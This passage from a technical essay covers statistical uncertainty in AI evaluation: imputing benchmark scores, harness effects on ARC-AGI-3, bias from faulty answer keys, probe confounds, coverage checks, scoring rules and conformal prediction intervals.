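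Keeping only clear cases may also leave the region between them unlabeled. A distance-based kernel would widen the error bar there if its length scale is short enough, but a linear probe would interpolate between the two groups with much more confidence. Keeping a random sample of all inputs and recording every person's label avoids both problems, but makes the training data noisier.

### Predicting stronger models

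A new model can also differ from the old ones in ways that cannot be learned from any set of old scores. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from at most 50 of its questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The methods could learn from the complete results of some models, called source models, before predicting the accuracy of the others.

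When the researchers divided the models at random, a simple method did better than most of the others. It fits a ridge regression that predicts a source model's full accuracy from its answers to a random sample of questions. On average, this reduced the error by 37% compared with using a new model's average score on the sample as the estimate. As in Smola's tests, choosing the questions carefully made little difference.

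When the researchers used the weaker models as sources and the strongest as targets, most methods no longer beat the sample average. On ImageNet, the regression more than halved the error when the source models covered the full range of accuracy. When all the source models were below 80% accuracy, it still helped with similar models, but its predictions became much worse for stronger ones.

A simplified example suggests one reason. Suppose no source model solved the hardest 20% of the questions. Results on those questions never vary in the training data, so the ridge regression gives them no weight. If a new model answers everything correctly, the regression predicts about 80%, the score of a source model that solved all the other questions. The plain sample average gives the correct 100%.

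One method beat the sample average even for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from augmented inverse propensity weighting, which, like CollabEval, uses a random sample to correct a model's predictions. In the example, the new model's correct answers to the hardest sampled questions would raise the estimate. But the benefit was modest and shrank as the new models outperformed the source models by more, because the estimate relies mostly on the random sample when the predictions are poor.

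BenchPress appears to do better on new models. For the test described in the first section, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. The typical median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Part of this improvement comes only from counting the known scores as perfect predictions. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, and with ten of them known its reported median error is 0.5 points. If all the other scores received predictions, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones. A typical model in the test has 34 scores. If its errors are roughly normally distributed, the reported figures correspond to median errors of about 9, 6 and 4.5 points on the unknown scores. Known scores still help, but much less than the drop to 2.57 suggests.

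The test also needs recent models for comparison. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided all 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest or the middle third, using three known scores for each target model. The middle third gave better predictions. Strongly correlated models help too, as noted earlier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos connect this to Zhang and colleagues' finding that these methods depend on similarity between models.

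These results are compatible because newer models are not always stronger. The 27 later models include small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, which are weaker than many of their predecessors, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose targets above the range of their source models. The comparisons also differ because BenchPress predicts scores for empty cells, where there is no random sample of answers whose average it would have to beat. BenchPress's test is therefore good evidence that it can predict scores for an ordinary release with similar predecessors, but weak evidence that it can do so for a model that surpasses all its predecessors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves consider a method based on scaling trends better suited to that task.

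The error bars may not widen when the new model is unlike the old ones. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the Gaussian formula gives a 95% half-width of 8.5 points both for an average model and for one three standard deviations above average. Ordinary regression on eight models with both scores gives 12.2 points for the first and 17.9 for the second. The extra width for the second model reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not the possibility that the relationship stops being linear beyond the data.

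### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely, shows how poorly past models' scores can predict a new model's score. The best score of any leading model at the benchmark's March release was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

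Scores between 0 and 0.50 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.25 points. The September score was therefore more than 240 standard deviations above the best score in March. The models had nearly the same scores in March only because the benchmark was so hard that its scores could not distinguish them. A method that took its error bars from those scores would have ranked this benchmark among the safest to predict.

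The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it has available while working. The score was 99.9%. The two scores differ by 37 percentage points, or 6.4 on the logit scale used by BenchPress, which is more than the 5.8 gained between March and September.

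One could widen an interval to allow for the choice of harness. If harnesses typically shift scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, a prediction with a standard deviation of 4.4 points would need one of 6.7. That is still too narrow for a harness that changes the result by 37 points, so it is better to specify the harness before predicting the score.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* gives each combination of model, harness, harness version and reasoning effort its own row, so the same model with two harnesses counts as two systems. BenchPress keeps one row per model, which can mix scores from different harnesses. The competition's approach makes it clearer what each prediction refers to, but it spreads the available results over more rows.

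Contestants also have to predict answers on entirely new benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab randomly assigns whole benchmarks to a public training pool or a private test pool, so the test benchmarks should not be systematically easier or more popular than the training ones. For each system and test benchmark, it reveals 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31 answers, and measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are at each stage. With no answers revealed, a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 in March has no history that could mislead the predictor, but the predictor has only descriptions of the system and the questions.

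### Precise about the wrong quantity

Even an accurate prediction of a reported score can be a poor estimate of what the reader wants to know. The total error has two parts:

estimate − intended quantity = (estimate − measured quantity) + (measured quantity − intended quantity)

The error bars in this field measure sampling error but not bias. Suppose mistakes in an answer key lower a model's expected score from 55% to 50%. A standard 95% interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the score under the faulty key. But as the test gets longer, the interval narrows around 50% and becomes less likely to contain the correct 55%.

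| Questions | Standard error | Coverage of 50%, the accuracy with the faulty key | Coverage of 55%, the correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 95% | 83% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 95% | 48% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 95% | 0.1% |

Imputation reproduces such faults. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that BenchPress will faithfully predict the scores of a badly constructed benchmark. If a fault affects older models in the same way, their scores make the faulty score easier to predict.

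Training aimed at a test can create the same gap even when the answer key is correct. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 similar prompts. Increasing the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. With 500 independent prompts, a 95% interval around 49.9% extends about 4.4 points on either side. The 26-point gain reflects real improvement on ArenaHard, but it is poor evidence of general improvement.

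A high correlation between two benchmarks doesn't establish that they measure the same ability. In the BenchPress matrix, a test of economically valuable tasks and a test of web search correlate at 0.99, but across only five models, all among the strongest available. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the correlation to general capability. If a company trained its next model specifically for web search, the model's score on the other test would be a poor guide to its search ability.

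When a probe measures the wrong quantity, it is often a concept that usually occurs together with the intended one. Suppose a probe is meant to detect deception but instead detects whether the text is about money, and the two agree in 95% of the labelled examples. If the probe classifies 950 of 1,000 test examples from the same source correctly, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 93.5% to 96.2%. But if the two agree in only 60% of the texts the probe is later used on, its accuracy on those texts is 60%.

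Sparse data makes this mistake harder to detect. As with the truth probes discussed earlier, only examples where the two concepts give different labels can show which one the probe has learned. A set of ten labelled examples has a 60% chance of containing no such case, and another hundred from the same source would contain about five. Deliberately collecting honest texts about money and deceptive texts about other subjects is far more efficient.

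## Testing and correcting the stated uncertainty

Researchers can test stated uncertainty by hiding some values they already know, predicting them, and comparing the errors with the stated intervals. They need this test because an interval alone doesn't show whether the kernel, the correlations or the choice of data behind it was wrong. If the intervals are too narrow or too wide, the same errors can help correct them. Sparse data makes both testing and correction harder, because holding out values for testing leaves fewer for fitting.

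### Counting how many intervals contain the truth

The first step is to hide some known scores, compute a 90% interval for each from the remaining data, and count how many intervals contain the hidden score. These must be prediction intervals, because the hidden scores are noisy readings.

Suppose 18 of 20 intervals contain the truth. That is exactly 90%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for the true coverage is very wide.

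| Hidden values | Intervals that contain them | True coverage compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

Intervals with a true coverage of only 78% would contain at least 18 of 20 values about 15% of the time. The table also assumes independent errors, but errors on the same model's scores are often correlated, so 100 hidden scores from ten models can be much less informative than one score from each of 100 models.

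Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage where data are sparse, as in the first section's example, so the next step is to measure coverage separately for cases with more and less supporting data. In a score matrix, hidden cells can be grouped by how many scores the model and the benchmark have. Activations can be grouped by their kernel correlation with the nearest labelled example. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the errors, because with enough groups, at least one will look bad by chance.

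The group of estimates built on sparse data is often too small to test. If four of five intervals contain the truth, the true coverage could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. One remedy is to create more of these estimates, for example by hiding all but three of a model's thirty scores.

### Errors in units of the stated standard deviation

A count ignores how far an interval missed. Standardising the errors keeps that information:

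z = (hidden value − estimate) / stated standard deviation

If the stated distributions are normal and correct, z averages 0 and z² averages 1. An average z far from 0 means the estimates are biased. An average z² of 4 means the errors are typically twice as large as stated. With 20 independent cases, a correct method gives an average z² between 0.48 and 1.71 about 95% of the time. Twenty cases are therefore usually enough to detect stated widths that are wrong by a factor of two, but often too few to detect an error of 20%.

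A Gaussian process allows this check without refitting. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, uses a standard shortcut for predicting each reading from all the others. If B is the inverse matrix (K + τ²I)⁻¹, then for reading i

error = (By)ᵢ / Bᵢᵢ

variance = 1 / Bᵢᵢ

In the two-reading example, the readings 1.0 and 1.2 have standardised errors of 0.39 and 0.74. The contradictory readings 1.0 and −1.2 have standardised errors of 1.90 and −2.00, so each is about two standard deviations from the value predicted using the other. The shortcut holds the hyperparameters fixed. If a researcher fitted them to all the readings, the errors will look too small, so it is safer to refit them for each held-out reading.

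A histogram of z can reveal problems that averages miss. In *Conformalized matrix completion*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2023) plotted one for a low-rank predictor on artificial tables whose true rank was 8. The histogram matched the standard normal curve when the assumed rank was 8, but not when it was 50, because the extra factors fitted noise. The method then underestimated the remaining noise, so its intervals were too narrow.

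### Scoring the whole distribution

Coverage alone is a poor way to choose between methods. A method that gave an interval of 0 to 100 for nine benchmarks and an empty interval for the tenth would have 90% coverage. *Scoring rules* avoid this problem by giving each prediction a penalty that depends on both its error and its stated width.

The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the method gave to the hidden value. For a normal prediction with error e and standard deviation σ,

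log score = log σ + e²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the whole stated distribution with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the stated probability that the value is at most t, and H(t) is 0 below the hidden value and 1 from there upwards. For a normal prediction this becomes

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. Lower is better for both rules. The CRPS is in the same units as the benchmark score and equals the absolute error when σ is zero.

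| Stated standard deviation | Log score, error of 3 | Log score, error of 20 | CRPS, error of 3 | CRPS, error of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.59 | 14.81 | 1.8 | 17.7 |
| 10 points | 3.27 | 5.22 | 2.7 | 14.5 |

Both rules are *proper*, meaning no stated distribution has a better expected score than the true one. But they can rank two wrong distributions differently. Suppose the error is 3 points in 90% of cases and 20 points in the rest. The wide distribution then has the better average log score (3.46, against 3.81 for the narrow one), but the narrow distribution has the better average CRPS (3.39, against 3.88 for the wide one). The log score seems the better choice when overconfidence would be harmful, as when someone wants to skip a safety evaluation, although a single extreme miss can dominate the average in a small test.

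For a probe, the log score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. This depends only on the posterior mean of p. A mean of 0.5 gets the same score whether the interval for p is 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.03 to 0.98, so checking the interval's width requires several labels for the same input. If p is close to 0.5, about half of ten labels should be positive, whereas under a flat distribution for p every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

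### Hiding the right values

Hiding cells at random tests the easy case, because the table usually still contains many of the model's other scores, the most closely related models are still there, and the hidden scores are ones that somebody chose to publish. The hidden values should instead resemble the gaps that the method will have to fill.

| Real task | What to hide |
|---|---|
| Predict a new model from five scores | All but five of one model's scores, and every model released later |
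| Predict scores on a new benchmark | The benchmark's whole column, or all but a few scores |
| Predict a model stronger than any tested so far | All the strongest models, for testing only |
| Read a concept in a new kind of input | Every labelled example from one source, such as all sketches |

How the models are split for testing can completely change the result. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that do well on a random split can fail on stronger models.

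*Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports a similar failure for scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the computation used to train it. In a simulation, ordinary 95% regression intervals had a joint coverage of 61% at scales beyond those used for fitting. If joint coverage means that every interval in a run must contain its true value, this is less alarming than it looks, because ten independent and correct 95% intervals would all do so about 60% of the time. The paper also proves that such intervals contain the true value too rarely once the extrapolation goes far enough.

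Realistic tests have fewer independent cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could draw about 20,000 predictions from randomly hidden cells, but their test on newly released models included only 27. A rough answer for the real task is still better than a precise one for an easier task. But however we choose which published scores to hide, they can't stand in for unpublished ones.

### Rescaling and recalibrating

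The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by the square root of the average z². For Smola's predictions on the BenchPress snapshot, the ratio of actual to implied error variance is 1.09/0.43, so the factor is the square root of that ratio, or 1.59. If a researcher estimates the factor from 20 cases with normally distributed errors, the 95% interval for the factor runs from 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate.

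Rescaling keeps the relative widths of the intervals, so it works only if those were right. Papadopoulos notes that several recent methods rescale a Gaussian process's standard deviations, but that none guarantees the required coverage under every kind of model error.

A single factor also can't correct the shape of the distribution. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the stated distribution is normal with the correct variance. The 90% intervals then contain the true value 92% of the time, but the 99% intervals contain it only 97.8% of the time.

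*Recalibrating quantiles* adjusts each level separately. For each hidden value, one records its percentile in the distribution stated for it. If 95% of the hidden values fell below their stated 98th percentiles, the stated 98th percentile becomes the new 95th. This takes a lot of data, since only about one in 20 hidden values lies beyond the true 95th percentile. Papadopoulos warns that recalibration requires setting aside a substantial part of the data and can work poorly when data are scarce.

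Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a similar idea to turn BenchPress's risk score into a trust probability. They sort hidden cells into bins by risk and count how many predictions in each bin were within a chosen number of points of the true score. They then adjust the results so that a higher risk never gets a higher probability.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses errors on held-out cases, but it comes with a guarantee that holds for small samples and wrong models. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a 90% interval:

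1. Divide the known values at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. For each calibration case, divide the absolute error by the stated standard deviation. Call this ratio R.
4. Sort the n ratios and let q be the kth smallest, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up.
5. For a new case, report the estimate plus or minus q times its stated standard deviation.

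The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of all n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new case's R is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 90%. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or the kernel is wrong. If the stated standard deviations are poor, the intervals will be wider than necessary but will keep their average coverage.

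For a 90% interval with nine calibration cases, k is 9 and q is the largest ratio. With eight cases, k is still 9, but there are only eight ratios. Using the largest would guarantee only 8/9, or 89%, coverage, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration cases, a 95% interval at least 19, and a 99% interval at least 99.

Suppose the nine ratios are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.4. In the earlier example, the estimate for a missing score was 73.5 with a standard deviation of 4.4. Its conformal interval is 73.5 ± 10.6, compared with 73.5 ± 7.2 if the errors were normal and the stated standard deviation were correct. With the weaker correlation, the estimate was 67.5 with a standard deviation of 8.7, and the conformal interval is 67.5 ± 20.9. If step 3 used the errors without dividing them, both conformal intervals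 would have the same width.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A researcher has only one calibration set, and if it is small, the coverage it gives can be far from 90%. If no two ratios are equal, that coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

| Calibration cases | 95% range of the actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 9 | 66% to nearly 100% |
| 99 | 83% to 95% |
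| 999 | 88% to 92% |

Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves that split conformal methods have a high probability of coming close to the desired coverage for the particular calibration set used. This gives little assurance with nine cases, as the first row shows.

### Conformal Gaussian processes

Split conformal prediction wastes data when readings are sparse. With 12 readings, nine would go to calibration, leaving only three for fitting. Papadopoulos instead applies full conformal prediction, which uses every reading for both purposes. For each candidate value of the new reading, the method adds the candidate to the n existing readings, computes an error ratio for all n + 1, and finds the share whose ratio is at least as large as the candidate's. The 90% interval consists of the candidates for which this share is above 10%.

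There are infinitely many candidates, but for a Gaussian process each signed error is a linear function of the candidate, so the share can change at only a finite number of points. Checking those points and the gaps between them is enough. Full conformal prediction still needs nine readings for a finite 90% interval, because the candidate always counts towards the share, making it at least 1/(n + 1) with n readings.

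The guarantee depends on treating the candidate exactly like the known readings. Fitting hyperparameters only to the known readings breaks this symmetry, so the guarantee strictly holds only if the researcher fixes them beforehand or refits them for every candidate.

*Cross-conformal prediction* is a compromise that rotates the calibration set, as in cross-validation. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) applies it to Gaussian processes that stand in for slow industrial simulations, and scales the errors by the posterior standard deviation. The resulting interval widths varied from case to case much as Bayesian ones do, and correlated significantly with the actual local errors. Papadopoulos cautions that the method lacks the complete theoretical validity of the split and full versions. For jackknife+, a related method that leaves out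 one reading at a time, nominal 90% intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value only at least 80% of the time.

### Conformal intervals for score matrices

If some cells in a table are more likely to be filled than others, the filled cells are not exchangeable with the empty ones. Gui and colleagues correct for this by estimating the probability p that each cell is filled and weighting the calibration cells by (1 − p)/p. A filled cell with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 9 because it is more like the empty cells. The cutoff q is then a weighted percentile of the error ratios. The method guarantees the target coverage on average over the empty cells, minus an allowance for errors in the estimated probabilities.

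In tests on four kinds of artificial tables with 500 rows and 500 columns, the low-rank model's own intervals were too narrow in three of them when the assumed rank was too high, and tended to be too wide in the fourth, which had heavy-tailed noise. The conformal intervals' coverage stayed close to 90% in all four, whatever the assumed rank. In a table of daily sales at 1,115 shops, where some cells were more likely to be hidden than others, coverage fell to 75% for the model's own intervals at high assumed ranks but stayed near 90% for the conformal intervals. The conformal intervals' coverage fell slightly short of 90% when the noisiest cells were also the least likely to be filled.

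The weights show when relevant data is scarce. Suppose 100 calibration cells have p = 0.5 and a weight of 1 each, and an empty cell has p = 0.05 and a weight of 19. The empty cell holds 19/119, or 16%, of the total weight. That exceeds 10%, so its 90% interval is infinite even with 100 calibration cells. Gui and colleagues use one cutoff for the whole table to save computation, so a single such cell would make every interval infinite.

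In principle, the weights could correct for laboratories that publish only good scores, because the theory allows p to depend on the score. But p has to be estimated from which cells are filled, and a typical model gives each row and each column its own tendency to be filled. Such a model can't detect that a particular result stayed unpublished because it was bad.

BenchPress has no such weights. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put their risk score in place of the standard deviation and set the cutoff from randomly hidden published scores. They compared three versions of the risk score by the width of the resulting intervals, in points:

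| Risk score based on | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between methods | 19.4 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Data support | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

At that width, a 90% interval around a prediction of 70 runs from 56.5 to 83.5, which is too wide to settle most comparisons between closely matched models. This interval is a more useful guide to what BenchPress can replace than its median error of 4.6 points. The widths also show that large misses are more common than they would be with normal errors. With both kinds of information, the 95% interval is 1.81 times as wide as the 80% interval. That ratio would be 1.53 for normal errors and 1.81 for a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

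Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not report how often the 90% intervals contained the true score, but they did measure this for 80% intervals in a separate test on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. They hid ten scores per benchmark and varied how many of the others the predictor could use.

| Scores revealed on the benchmark | Median error | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
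| 5 | 5.8 points | 79.9% | 32.3 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 79.8% | 25.3 points |
| 15 | 4.9 points | 80.0% | 23.3 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 79.8% | 23.0 points |

The design almost ensures that coverage looks excellent. Each benchmark's cutoff came from the errors on the other 22, so overall coverage had to be close to 80% even if it was 60% on some benchmarks and 95% on others. The interval widths are more informative. Going from five scores to ten narrows the interval by 22%, while going from 15 to 20 narrows it by about 1%.

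The roughly 20,000 predictions behind the 90% intervals come from only 2,604 scores, which the researchers hid repeatedly over 30 rounds. For each round, they trained the risk model and set the cutoff on the other 29 rounds, which include errors on many of the same scores. This overlap probably makes the intervals somewhat too narrow for cells whose scores are unknown. Hiding each score in only one round would avoid the problem, as would measuring coverage on scores published after the matrix was complete.

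### Two meanings of a 90% interval

If its prior and kernel are right, a Gaussian process's 90% interval contains the value of a particular empty cell with probability 90%, given the readings. A conformal 90% interval comes from a procedure that succeeds at least 90% of the time over repeated draws of calibration data and new cases like those in the calibration set, so the 90% describes the method's success rate across cases rather than the probability for one cell.

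Supporters of the Bayesian interpretation can point out that people usually care about the case in front of them. A laboratory deciding whether to run one dangerous-capability test gains little from knowing that intervals for other tests are usually right. The Bayesian calculation also works with two readings, when a conformal interval would be infinite, and it gives the covariances needed for averages and rankings. But the probability is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and these are harder to check with fewer readings. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) combines the two approaches for data that arrive over time, and cites this dependence on assumptions as a reason not to rely on the coverage of the Bayesian intervals.

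Conformal prediction is useful because its coverage guarantee holds even when the kernel or rank is wrong. But it still assumes exchangeability, which the previous section's unpublished scores and unusually strong models violate. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee doesn't ensure coverage in any particular region where data are sparse. The first section's 100 intervals would satisfy a 90% guarantee despite failing half the time in such regions. Duchi also studies approximate coverage within chosen groups, which partly addresses this problem, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

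The disagreement matters less in practice, because one can use a Gaussian process to set the relative widths of the intervals and conformal prediction to set their overall scale. With a hundred or more suitable calibration cases, this combination seems the best default. With fewer than about twenty, the conformal cutoff is a rough estimate, and reporting the Bayesian interval under several plausible kernels is more informative. Scaling by the posterior standard deviation widens the intervals in regions with little data if the kernel is reasonable, but it doesn't extend the conformal coverage guarantee to those regions. For example, if all the labelled pictures are photographs, calibration can correct a probe's error bars for photographs, but how much wider they are for sketches still depends entirely on the kernel.
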